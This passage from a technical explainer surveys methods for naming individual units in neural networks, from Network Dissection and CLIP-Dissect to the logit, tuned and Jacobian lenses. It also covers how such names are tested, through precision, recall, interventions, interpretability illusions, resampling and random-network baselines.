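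Mu and Andreas also named units in a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, building the names from words and parts of speech. Several units detected shortcuts. One made the answer "contradiction" more likely when the first sentence contained "man" and the second did not. The better a unit's name fitted, the less accurate the network tended to be when that unit was active (a correlation of −0.60), whereas in the image network the correlation was 0.31. Simple names fitted these units because they detected patterns that were too basic for the task.

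Another unit scored 0.59, far above the average for the image network. Its name amounts to "the first sentence contains a noun, and the second doesn't contain 'sleeping', 'alone' or 'nobody'". This is true of most sentence pairs, so it would overlap heavily with any unit that is active most of the time, without explaining what the unit does. Mu and Andreas marked this unit "unclear".

The remaining restriction was that people had to mark every concept in the images. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) let users write their own list of concepts and used another network to mark them. It also divided each unit's activations into five ranges and named each range separately, because a unit may respond weakly to one thing and strongly to another. The names fitted about as well as those based on human marking. For the strongest activations,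 the average score was 0.079 when the network marked the concepts and 0.070 when people did.

With this method, someone who sees "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" can add "vertical rails" to the list of concepts and run the program again. But the network that draws the masks assigns every pixel to a concept on the list, like a classifier with no unit for "none of these". It will label the rails as some other concept until the user thinks to add "vertical rails".

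### Choosing from a list of words

CLIP, the model that compares images with text, makes it possible to propose names without any masks. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, did this in three steps:

1. Use CLIP to measure how well every word on a list matches every image in the probing set.
2. Record the unit's average activation over each image.
3. Choose the word whose pattern of matches across the images is most similar to the unit's pattern of activations.

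Their list usually contained the 20,000 most common English words. The choice of similarity measure mattered a great deal. One good measure compares how well a word $t$ fits the set $B_k$ of images that activate unit $k$ most with how well it fits images in general:

$$\mathrm{score}(t)=\log p(t\mid B_k)-\lambda\log p(t)$$

Here $p(t\mid B_k)$ is the product of the word's probabilities for the images in $B_k$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly to penalise words that fit almost everything. Suppose CLIP gives "animal" probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 for the three most activating images, and gives "dog" 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5. The products are 0.10 and 0.08, so "animal" fits slightly better. But if the general probabilities are 0.2 for "animal" and 0.05 for "dog", the scores with $\lambda=1$ are −0.69 and 0.47, and the program chooses "dog". (The version that Oikarinen and Weng preferred also gives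 each image a weight, instead of treating it as simply inside or outside the set.)

The method was tested on output units because their correct names are known. The table shows the average similarity between the chosen and correct names for a network with 1,000 ImageNet categories. A separate text-encoding network measured the similarity, and 1 means the names are the same.

| Stock of possible names | Similarity to the correct name |
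|---|---|
| Broden's concepts | 0.42 |
| 3,000 words | 0.42 |
| 10,000 words | 0.47 |
| 20,000 words | 0.53 |
| ImageNet's own category names | 0.97 |

The network, images and procedure were the same in every row. A list of single words can't include "sea lion", which is one of ImageNet's categories. A program does extremely well when its list contains the exact names, but nobody knows which names to list for hidden units.

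The probing images also affect the similarity, which fell from 0.53 to 0.37 when Oikarinen and Weng kept the same 20,000 words but used small photographs from another dataset.

These methods can also miss the right name when it is on the list. In a network that recognises 365 kinds of place, 267 of the output units had names that were also in Broden. Network Dissection found the exact name for 44% of these, and CLIP-Dissect found it for 58%. Hidden units have no correct names to compare with, so Oikarinen and Weng also asked people to judge the names they were given. In a sample of 500 units, people considered CLIP-Dissect's name a good match for 65.5% on average.

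CLIP's biases affect the results. Oikarinen and Weng found that their program sometimes chose a higher-level concept than the one the unit detected. For example, the images that most activate a unit that responds to stripes may well show zebras. Because CLIP matches words with whole images, the program may then name the unit "zebra" instead of "stripes".

### Choosing from a hierarchy of classes

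In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) used logical reasoning, instead of another neural network, to search a hierarchy of about 2 million Wikipedia classes for a matching class. They applied this method, Concept Induction, to the 64 units in a late hidden layer of a network that recognises ten kinds of scene.

For each unit, the positive set $P$ contains the images that produce at least 80% of the unit's highest activation. The negative set $N$ contains the images that produce at most 20%. The program looks for a class, or a combination such as "bed and pillow", that includes the positive images and excludes the negative ones:

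$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{positives included}+\text{negatives excluded}}{|P|+|N|}$$

Suppose there are 10 positive and 90 negative images. A class that includes 9 of the positives and 3 of the negatives has a coverage of (9 + 87)/100 = 0.96. But a class that includes no images has a coverage of 0.90. So when most images are negative, high coverage is not very impressive by itself.

The program also had far fewer than 2 million names to choose from. It connected images to the hierarchy only through the objects people had listed for each image, and only when the spelling matched exactly. It could therefore use only the names of those objects or of the broader classes above them. If a unit responded to glare, for example, the program would have to name it after objects that often appear in bright pictures.

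Dalal and colleagues also tested each proposed name by searching the web for new images of what it described and running them through the network. They considered a name confirmed if at least 80% of these images activated the unit, regardless of how many other images did so too. One unit, with the proposed name "cross walk", was active for 165 of 186 new images of crosswalks (88.7%) and for 28.9% of the images found for other names.

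Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, repeated the procedure with a different network and a scene dataset called SUN2012. They confirmed names for 32 of 64 units. Some of these units were much more selective than others:

| Unit | Name | Active for images of the name | Active for other images |
|---|---|---|---|
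| 47 | crosswalk | 81.3% | 23.4% |
| 22 | dishwasher | 96.2% | 24.6% |
| 54 | snowy mountain | 92.5% | 40.8% |
| 28 | cars | 97.5% | 72.8% |
| 23 | fence | 98.8% | 77.9% |

A unit that was active for every image would meet the 80% rule for any name, so meeting the rule is weak evidence without the last column. The published medians also suggest that almost any activation above zero counted as active.

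Sen Sarma and colleagues therefore used a second test, on images they had set aside, to check whether each unit was *more* active for images that matched its name than for other images. They tested 32 of the original 64 units, and 29 passed. The three that failed were the unit for "plant", one of the two for "cars" and one of the two for "field". Passing only means that a unit's activations tend to be higher for matching images, so the unit for "fence" passed as well.

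Six of the confirmed units were all named "snowy mountain", which was also one of the ten scenes the network was trained to recognise. A unit this close to the output may help identify the whole scene.

In the 2024 study, Dalal and colleagues compared their method, Concept Induction, with CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4. They gave GPT-4 the lists of objects in the positive and negative images and asked what distinguished the two groups. Concept Induction produced the most confirmed names, with 19 different ones, compared with 14 for GPT-4 and 5 for CLIP-Dissect. But many of GPT-4's names applied to several units, and it had confirmed names for the most units, with 27, compared with 20 for Concept Induction and 8 for CLIP-Dissect.

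### Descriptions by a language model

A language model can also write a description in its own words, which removes the fixed list. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe units in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. Their method is known as explain, simulate, score:

1. GPT-4 reads passages of text along with the unit's activation on each token, and writes a short description of what activates it.
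2. GPT-4 reads other passages with only the description, and predicts the unit's activation on each token.
3. A program calculates the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Suppose the unit's actual activations on "the", "dog", "and" and "puppy" are 0, 8, 0 and 2. If the description is "the word 'dog'", the simulated activations might be 0, 10, 0 and 0, and their correlation with the actual activations is 0.97. If the description is "words for dogs of any age", they might be 0, 10, 0 and 10, and the correlation falls to 0.76. The second description includes "puppy", but it scores lower because it omits that the unit responds to "puppy" only weakly.

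Just over 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 hidden units, or about a third of one percent, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. Most descriptions scored poorly. This result is now mainly of historical interest, since both the model that wrote the descriptions and the model it described are several generations old.

A score may be low because the unit has no simple category, because GPT-4 failed to find the category, or because the description is right but hard to use in a simulation. For example, if a unit tracks the number of characters since the last line break, a model that counts badly will predict its activations badly even with a perfect description. There are an enormous number of possible names, but each must be a short description that one model can write and another can apply.

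Many later methods describe a whole list of activations at once, taken at one point in a text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) groups these methods into three types. One type inserts the activations into a prompt so that the model itself can describe them. Another trains a separate model to answer questions about them.

The third type, a natural-language autoencoder, turns the activations into text and then tries to reconstruct them from the text alone. As in explain, simulate, score, a good description must contain enough information to recover the activations. All three types can express phrases and relationships that no word list contains, but they take much more compute to run and can produce plausible descriptions that have no basis in the activations.

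### Equations as names

If a network's inputs are measured quantities, the best name for a unit may be an equation. *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients* (Wetzel, 2024) starts from the fact that a unit can depend on a simple quantity without being equal to it. If the quantity is $g=x_1^2+2x_2^2$, the unit might compute $f=g^3$ or a much more complicated function of $g$. $f$ and $g$ contain the same information, so someone who fitted an equation directly to $f$ could easily miss the simpler $g$.

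Their slopes reveal the connection. The gradient of a function is the list of its slopes with respect to each input. If $f=\phi(g)$ for some function $\phi$, then

$$\nabla f=\phi'(g)\,\nabla g$$

so the two gradients lie along the same line at every point. At $x_1=x_2=1$, the gradient of $g$ is (2, 4) and the gradient of $g^3$ is (54, 108). Dividing each by its length gives (0.447, 0.894) in both cases. Wetzel's program records these directions for the network, then searches through possible equations for one whose gradients have the same directions.

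He tested it on the output unit of networks that divided points into two groups according to a known formula. It recovered $x_1^2+2x_2^2$ and several other formulas either exactly or closely. In one case, the points belonged to the first group when

$$\frac{x_1x_2}{(x_3-x_4)^2+(x_5-x_6)^2}>1$$

and the program returned $x_1x_2-\big((x_3-x_4)^2+(x_5-x_6)^2\big)$, with a subtraction in place of the division. Wetzel suggests that this is an approximation. But the two formulas also draw exactly the same boundary, because a positive number divided by another is above 1 exactly when their difference is above 0. The labels gave the network no reason to prefer division, so the subtraction may be what it learned.

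Another experiment shows why one has to study the unit as well as the data. In every training example, $x_1x_2$ and $x_3x_4$ were either both above 1 or both below it, so either product was enough to classify the points. An equation fitted directly to the labels used only $x_1x_2$. The network had combined the two products, and the gradient method found $x_1x_2+x_3x_4$.

The program built equations of limited length from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, sines and exponentials, so it could only approximate a quantity that needed anything else. It also returned several equations, some more accurate and others simpler, and a person had to choose one. Wetzel argues that the method works for hidden units too, but all his experiments used output units with two to six inputs. An equation in 50,000 pixel values would probably be too complicated to serve as a name.

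### Patterns without names

Lee and Vijayan (2024), in *Searching for Internal Symbols Underlying Deep Learning*, looked for patterns of activation that recurred in a hidden layer and called each one a symbol. They did not require these categories to match anything people recognise.

They used images from 78 ImageNet categories and located the main object in each image. They then recorded the activations of a whole layer at nine positions on the object, compressed each list of activations to three numbers, and grouped similar lists with a clustering program. Each cluster became a symbol, identified only by its number. A symbol describes a pattern across many units, so it doesn't name any one of them.

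To test whether the symbols meant anything, the researchers counted how often each one appeared with each category, then used the counts to predict the category of new images. In one network, these predictions were right about 22% of the time using symbols from an early layer and about 80% of the time using those from the last layer they studied, compared with 1.3% for guessing.

The high figure for the last layer is expected because that layer feeds the output units, and training pushes the categories apart there. Symbols in the early layers rarely belonged to a single category, yet they predicted the category far better than chance. They may stand for features that many categories share, but counting categories can't identify those features.

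The method doesn't use a fixed list of words, but Lee and Vijayan limited it to 1,000 symbols per layer, and most layers reached that limit. Raising the limit to 2,500 in a further test made little difference to the predictions. This suggests that 1,000 symbols were enough to predict these 78 categories, though not necessarily to describe everything the layer represents. The symbols are discrete but, like Franklin's tags, have no rules for combining them.

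### Reading hidden layers in the output vocabulary

A language model has its own stock of names, because each of its output units stands for a token. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a vector called the residual stream runs through the network at each position in the text. Each layer adds to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token, and uses softmax to get the probabilities of the next token:

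$$p=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_{\text{final}})\big)$$

Here $h_{\text{final}}$ is the vector after the last layer, and "norm" rescales it. The logit lens applies the same calculation to the vector $h_\ell$ after an earlier layer $\ell$:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

The logit lens shows which tokens the model would predict if it skipped all the layers after a given one. This works fairly well near the end of the network but badly in earlier layers, which may arrange the same information differently.

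The tuned lens corrects for this with a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

$$\text{tuned lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell)\big)$$

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring the result as close as possible to the model's final prediction. But this rewards the lens for predicting the answer early. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found that when a model had to work out an intermediate result, the tuned lens tended to show the final answer instead.

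Their own method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how the hidden vector affects later ones. If someone changes $h_\ell$ slightly at position $t$, the final vectors at that position and every later position $t'$ will change too. The lens uses the average of these effects over 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad \text{J-lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

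The J-lens is the same as the logit lens if $J_\ell$ leaves every vector unchanged. For example, suppose the vectors have two entries, the row of $W_U$ for "dog" is (1, 0), and the row for "cat" is (0, 1). If $h_\ell$ is (0.5, 2), the logit lens ranks "cat" first. But if the later layers on average swap the two entries, $J_\ell h_\ell$ is (2, 0.5), and the J-lens ranks "dog" first.

In one test, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. When the model was partway through writing "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, though neither word was in the sentence. In the last few layers, it showed the next piece of "crookedly".

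The researchers also checked whether such readings affect what the model does. They asked it to think of something, such as a sport, and swapped the J-lens vectors of its choice and another item. The new item then became one of the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. Some effect was inevitable, because the lens is defined by its influence on future words. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own models, though Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

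Lenses are usually applied to the whole residual stream, but the same calculation can name a single unit. Multiplying $W_U$ by the unit's output weights shows which tokens the unit makes more likely. This names the unit after its effects, whereas Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect name it after the inputs that activate it. The two names can differ and both be correct. For example, a unit that becomes active after "New" and makes "York" more likely could be named "New" for its input or "York" for its effect.

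### When no token matches

A lens ranks every token in the vocabulary, so some token always comes first, even if none fits. The J-lens can only name concepts that have a single token. "Prompt injection", which means hiding instructions in a text that a model will read, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to realise that they belong together. If a concept is spread over many loosely related tokens, it may not stand out. Gurnee and colleagues describe ways to build vectors for longer phrases but expect that better ones are possible.

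The words also have no structure, so a reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show whether the model is representing the number of legs on one spider or the number of spiders.

Researchers can use the lens to name only a small part of the activations. Gurnee and colleagues recorded the model's activations as it prepared to talk about various concepts, then tried to rebuild each concept's vector from the J-lens vectors of 16 tokens. This typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variation. But this small part had the most influence on what the model said. When the researchers swapped only this part between two concepts, the new concept reached the top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

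A model can also use information that never appears in the lens. In another experiment, the model correctly continued a passage whose next word should be an adjective, but "adjective" was not among the lens's leading tokens anywhere in the passage. When the researchers asked which part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same text. The model must have represented the grammar in both cases, but the lens showed it only when the model was preparing to talk about it.

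Some readings make no sense to people, especially in roughly the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues can't yet tell whether these are noise from the averaging, concepts with no single token, or meaningful results they failed to recognise. They think the lens could help people notice when a model is planning something it doesn't mention, but they warn against relying on it alone. It might not clearly show a plan whose main idea has no single-token name, and it might entirely miss a habit that training has made automatic.

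## How can a neuron's name be tested?

A naming program returns the best name it can find for a unit, even if that name is poor. Testing the name requires first deciding what it means. Calling a hidden unit "dog" may mean that the unit is active whenever there is a dog, that it is active only when there is a dog, or that the rest of the network uses its activation as a sign of a dog. Any of these claims can be true while the others are false, so each needs its own test.

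Recall measures how reliably the unit responds to the thing, and precision measures how rarely it responds to anything else:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{dog photographs that activate the unit}}{\text{all dog photographs}}\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{\text{dog photographs that activate the unit}}{\text{all photographs that activate the unit}}$$

Suppose a collection includes 100 photographs of dogs, and the unit is active for 120 photographs, 80 of which show dogs. Its recall for "dog" is 80/100, or 0.80, and its precision is 80/120, or 0.67. Either number is easy to raise by itself. A unit that is active for every photograph has a recall of 1 for any name, and a unit that is active for only one photograph, of a poodle, has a precision of 1 for "dog". Dalal and colleagues tested only recall when they applied the 80% rule to new web images.

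(Some papers swap the two words. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, explain that the choice depends on whether one uses the name to predict the activation or the activation to predict the name. Here, recall always means the share of things that activate the unit, whatever a paper calls it.)

Neither number shows that the network uses the unit. To test that, one has to intervene by changing the unit's activation while keeping the input fixed, then check whether the output changes as the name predicts. For example, in the small network with the outputs "exactly one" and "both", hidden units A and B are both 1 when both inputs are on, and the output "both" is on. Setting A to 0 while leaving B at 1 turns "both" off and "exactly one" on, so the rest of the network evidently uses A as a sign that both inputs are on. If A's outgoing weights were zero, setting it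 to 0 would change nothing, even though its precision and recall for "both" would still be perfect. Setting Towell and Shavlik's "conformation" units to 0 would also change nothing, because the trained network did not use them.

### Why the strongest examples mislead

The quickest way to name a unit is to look at the ten or twenty inputs that activate it most. Suppose a unit is active for 1,000 sentences in a collection. Its top 20 sentences all contain dates, but only 150 of the 1,000 do. The name "dates" therefore has a precision of 100% on the top 20 but only 15% on all 1,000. A random 20 of the 1,000 would include about three sentences with dates, so someone who read those instead would be unlikely to name the unit "dates".

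A name can reasonably apply only to strong activations if whoever proposes it states the threshold, but the next layer receives the weak activations too. If the 150 dates have an average activation of 6 and the other 850 sentences an average of 2, the dates contribute 900 to the total and the others 1,700, so nearly two thirds of what the unit passes on comes from sentences unrelated to dates.

The strongest examples can't be used to detect poor recall either, because all of them activate the unit. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) shows how this affected the scores that OpenAI gave to GPT-4's descriptions of units in GPT-2 XL. Each score was based on ten passages, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a unit is active only for "2000" but is described as "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake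 can lower the score only if "2001" appears in one of the five random passages. If one passage in 1,000 contains it, the chance of that is $1-0.999^5$, or about 0.5%, so the description will almost always get a perfect score.

### One unit with three meanings

The name people give a neuron based on its strongest examples also depends on where the examples come from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied unit 221 in the last layer of BERT, a Google language model that turns a sentence into a list of 768 activations. The questions from the website Quora that activated the unit most were about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia sentences that activated it most described events and mostly began with a date. In a collection of novels, the top sentences described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Anyone who had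 used only one of these collections would have found a clear meaning for the unit and had no reason to doubt it.

To find out how common this was, the researchers ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model. They then prepared sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the strongest examples for a unit, the strongest examples for a random direction, or random sentences. A random direction is a sum of all 768 activations with random weights. Two people judged each set without knowing which kind it was.

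| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both people saw a pattern | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a unit | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Chosen at random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The patterns among the strongest examples were real in that two people usually saw them and random sentences seldom had them. But they appeared as often for random directions as for units, so a pattern is not evidence that training gave a particular unit a meaning. The patterns also changed between collections, and each unit had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

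Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. First, the collections occupy different regions of the space of activations, so the sentences at the far end of any direction differ between collections. Second, BERT puts similar sentences close together within a region, so ten sentences from the same far corner tend to share a subject, whichever direction was used to find them. Third, some people see patterns more readily than others; one annotator reported 0.56 patterns per set and another 1.6.

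The units still had some meaning, however. For about 1.6% of the pairings of a unit with a common word, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the unit's activation rose, and the direction was the same in all four collections. This share is small but far larger than chance would produce. Such trends involve the whole range of activations, so reading a unit's top ten sentences is a poor way to find them. The researchers recommended testing every name on several datasets.

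### Which score to trust

A single score has to penalise both names that are too broad and those that are too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with six animal pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit is active for the dogs and the cat, so the right name is "pet".

| Name | Precision | Recall | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
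| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Precision can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", and recall can't distinguish "pet" from "dog" or "cat". Intersection over union, which Network Dissection used, picks out the right name. So does the F1 score, the usual way to combine the two:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

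F1 always ranks names in the same order as intersection over union, because it equals $2\,\mathrm{IoU}/(1+\mathrm{IoU})$.

Oikarinen and colleagues reviewed 19 earlier studies and found that nearly all of the tests compare a list of the unit's activations for every input with a list of whether the named thing is present in each. The studies differ in who or what fills in the second list, which inputs they use, and how they compute a score from the two lists. Oikarinen and colleagues checked 18 scoring methods. They started from the correct name for a unit and randomly deleted half of its "present" marks to imitate a name that is too narrow. Separately, they doubled the number of marks by adding some at random to imitate a name that is too broad. A usable score should fall both times, and they required it to fall by at least a thousandth of its range for more than 90% of units.

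| Score | Fell for a name too narrow | Fell for a name too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98.7% of units | 0% |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Correlation, half the inputs from the strongest | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation, all inputs equally likely | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% |

These figures come from units in image and language models. Simulations of ideal units gave broadly similar results. Five scores passed throughout: correlation, cosine similarity (which is closely related to correlation), F1, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve.

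Most of the failures involve rare concepts. Suppose a unit is active for one input in 1,000 and its name fits perfectly. If half the marks are deleted, accuracy falls only from 100% to 99.95%, while intersection over union drops from 1 to 0.5. The fourth row of the table matters most for language models because it imitates how OpenAI chose its passages. Taking half the inputs from the unit's highest activations makes correlation behave much like precision, although the formula itself is sound.

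The researchers also tested the scores on units whose correct names they knew, such as output units, to see whether each score ranked correct unit-name pairs above incorrect ones. Correlation did best with 0.88, where 1 is perfect, and the version with half the inputs from the top got 0.66. A score that passes these checks is usable, but the marks in the second list may still be wrong, and the chosen inputs may not be representative.

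### Putting GPT-4's descriptions to the test

Huang and colleagues tested the best of OpenAI's descriptions for recall, precision and use. They took a random 300 of the units whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. (They counted about 1,700 such units, more than OpenAI's own figure of just over 1,000.)

To measure recall, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each description and write a sentence containing each one, then checked whether the unit activated. To measure precision, they searched a large body of text for words that activated the unit and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each one fitted the description. They checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid, and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones.

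Average recall was 0.64, average precision was 0.50, and average F1 was 0.56. Descriptions paired with random units had an F1 of zero, so GPT-4's descriptions matched their own units better than chance. But about half of the words that activated a typical unit did not fit its description. One unit described as "days of the week" was active for "Wednesday" but not for "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

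The test was strict in that it counted any activation above zero. OpenAI had said that a score above 0.8 meant the description accounted for most of a unit's *strongest* activations, and this may still be true of many of the 300. However, the original scores didn't help identify the better descriptions, since their correlation with F1 was −0.1. The scores all lay between 0.8 and 1, which makes a strong correlation unlikely, but one would still hope for a positive one.

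For the third claim, the researchers used a method called an interchange intervention. GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024 and "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. Suppose a unit has the description "years". The experimenter runs the sentence about 2000 and records the unit's activation, then runs the sentence about 2023 with that activation copied in. If the unit carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. In symbols, for a base sentence $b$ and a source sentence $s$,

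$$\tau\big(M_{a\leftarrow z}(b)\big)=\tau\big(M(s)\big)$$

where $z$ is the activation of unit $a$ on the source sentence, $M_{a\leftarrow z}$ is the model with that value copied in, and $\tau$ reads off the answer.

They built tasks of this kind for numbers, verbs, expressions of time, and places, which together covered about 80,000 of the descriptions. For each task, they changed a growing share of a layer's units. They chose either the units whose descriptions matched the concept with the highest scores, the units whose activations best tracked the concept in the test sentences, or random units. Except on the number task, changing units with matching descriptions changed the answer about as often as changing random ones. Units chosen for their activations had a much larger effect. In the first layer, the top 20% of these accounted for 80% of the effect.

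This is a worse result for the descriptions than the F1 of 0.56. Someone using them to choose which units to change, in order to edit what the model knows about places, would have done about as well choosing at random. Some descriptions may still be right about what activates their units. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single unit changed the answer. If hundreds of units together represent the year, replacing one leaves the others indicating 2023. A failed intervention on one unit may therefore mean that the name is wrong, that the network doesn't use the unit, or that other units serve the same function.

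One way around this is to intervene on a direction across many units at once, but researchers disagree about how to interpret the results. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that these interventions can create illusions of their own. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues answered that even intuitive and desirable explanations would count as illusions by Makelov's definition. They attributed the cases seen in practice to how Makelov's group trained and evaluated its method.

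Some descriptions were too vague to test properly. More than 30% of those in OpenAI's collection contained the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". "Related food items" could mean Italian food, pizza toppings or both, and the unit's precision depends on which meaning a tester chooses.

### From a sample to everything else

All these tests use a limited set of inputs, and a name that fits the set may fit other inputs less well. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how large the difference can be. They noticed that naming a unit is like training a classifier in reverse, because one searches for a concept that matches a given unit instead of a network that matches a given concept. The mathematical limits on how far a classifier's accuracy can drop on new data therefore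 apply to names as well.

Let $C$ be the list of possible names, $\mathrm{sim}(f,c)$ the true score of name $c$ for unit $f$ over all the inputs of interest, and $\widehat{\mathrm{sim}}(f,c)$ the score measured on a sample. If the list is finite and the sample consists of independent random draws from those inputs, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\big|\widehat{\mathrm{sim}}(f,c)-\mathrm{sim}(f,c)\big|\le r\!\left(\frac{\delta}{|C|}\right)\quad\text{for every } c \text{ in } C$$

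where $r$ is a margin of error that depends on the kind of score. For accuracy on $n$ inputs, $r(\delta)=\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2n)}$. The division by $|C|$ is there because the program picks the highest of many scores, and the highest is likely to be one that luck has raised. To keep the chance of any error beyond the margin below 5% with 1,000 names, each name can have a chance of only 0.005%.

With 10,000 images and 1,000 names, the margin is 0.023. The chosen name's score could be 0.023 too high and the best name's 0.023 too low, so the chosen name is at most 0.046 worse than the best one on the list. Lengthening the list to 20,000 names raises the margin only to 0.026.

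Names for rare concepts are much harder to test because recall uses only the inputs that contain the named thing. If it appears in one image in 1,000, only ten of the 10,000 images are useful, and the margin is 0.73, which guarantees nothing. In simulations by Yan and colleagues, accuracy settled fastest for both common and rare concepts, but it also failed the checks for narrow and broad names, so measuring it precisely does little to help choose a name.

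The theorem applies only to inputs from the same source as the sample. A name found on a large random sample of Quora questions should hold for other Quora questions, but the guarantee would not have helped anyone foresee the problem with unit 221. The theorem guarantees a name close to the best on the list, which may still be a poor one. A name is "faithful" here if it matches the activations, whether or not the network uses them.

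### A set of names instead of one

A naming program might give a neuron a different name if it were run on a slightly different sample. To check this, Yan and colleagues suggest repeating the search on resampled data. The program draws 10,000 images with replacement from the original 10,000, so some appear several times and others not at all, and finds the best name for the neuron on these images. It does this 100 times. Then it lists the names, starting with the most frequent, until they account for at least 95 runs. If "dog" is the best name in 70 runs, "wolf" in 20, "fox" in 6 and "cat" in 4, the list is "dog", "wolf" and "fox".

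In ResNet-50, a standard image network, a neuron's most frequent name came up in an average of 79% of the runs with Network Dissection and 67% with CLIP-Dissect. It took about two names to cover 90% of the runs with Network Dissection and three with CLIP-Dissect. In another network, ConvNeXt, the most frequent name from Network Dissection came up in only 28% of the runs, and it took seven names to cover 90%. Someone who saw only one run could not have known how much the name varied. For CLIP-Dissect, the 100 repetitions added only about 30% to the running time, because the program can reuse the activations.

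Yan and colleagues derive the confidence that the set contains the right name from the number of runs, how many of them the set covers, and the probability $p$ that a single run picks the wrong name, so the 95 runs don't imply 95% confidence. They assume that the right name is on the list and that its true score beats every other name's by at least some gap $\Delta$. Then $p$ is the value that makes the margin of error half of $\Delta$.

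The value of $p$ is very sensitive to the gap. With accuracy as the score, 10,000 images and 1,000 names, a gap of 0.05 gives a $p$ of 0.7%, so the right name is almost sure to be in the set. A gap of 0.04 gives 67%, and the theorem then guarantees almost nothing. Nobody knows the gap for a real hidden unit. The proof also assumes the runs are independent, although they all draw on the same 10,000 images and share whatever was unusual about them. A set with many names is still a useful warning, but a set with one name is weaker evidence, since a program with a poor list can make the same mistake 100 times.

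### Good scores for a random network

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the whole naming procedure to untrained language models. If the scores measure what a network has learned, they should be much lower for these models than for trained ones.

The researchers used the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billial weights. They trained sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a few active entries from a large learned dictionary, and named these entries rather than the units themselves. Each entry has its own activation, so a program can describe and score it like a unit. For 100 entries from each layer they studied, a language model (Llama 3.1, with 70 billion weights) wrote a description from examples. It then read passages with some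 words marked and used the description to judge whether the marked words were the ones that activated the entry. The score is the probability that the language model rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

They compared five versions of each model:

- the trained model;
- the model with every weight replaced by a random number, keeping the average and spread of each weight matrix;
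- the same, but with the trained input and output vectors for each token left in place;
- the model as it was before training began;
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's input vector, so that the same word looked different every time.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, and only the version with noise scored close to the level of guessing. Measures of how well the autoencoders reproduced the activations also tended to be similar for trained and random networks. The difference between trained and random networks was clearer in small models, where the random versions scored relatively low. Heap and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which the scores did separate trained from random single-layer models.

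Descriptions of random networks can be accurate. In a Pythia model before training, one entry was active for the word "papers", whether the passage was about essays, sandpaper or a vehicle's documents, so "the word 'papers'" is a correct name for it. Another entry responded to "trainers", and its strongest examples included tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes. The language model's description began with "people who train others", which fits only the coaches. The entry responded to the spelling rather than the meaning, because the untrained network had not learned any meanings.

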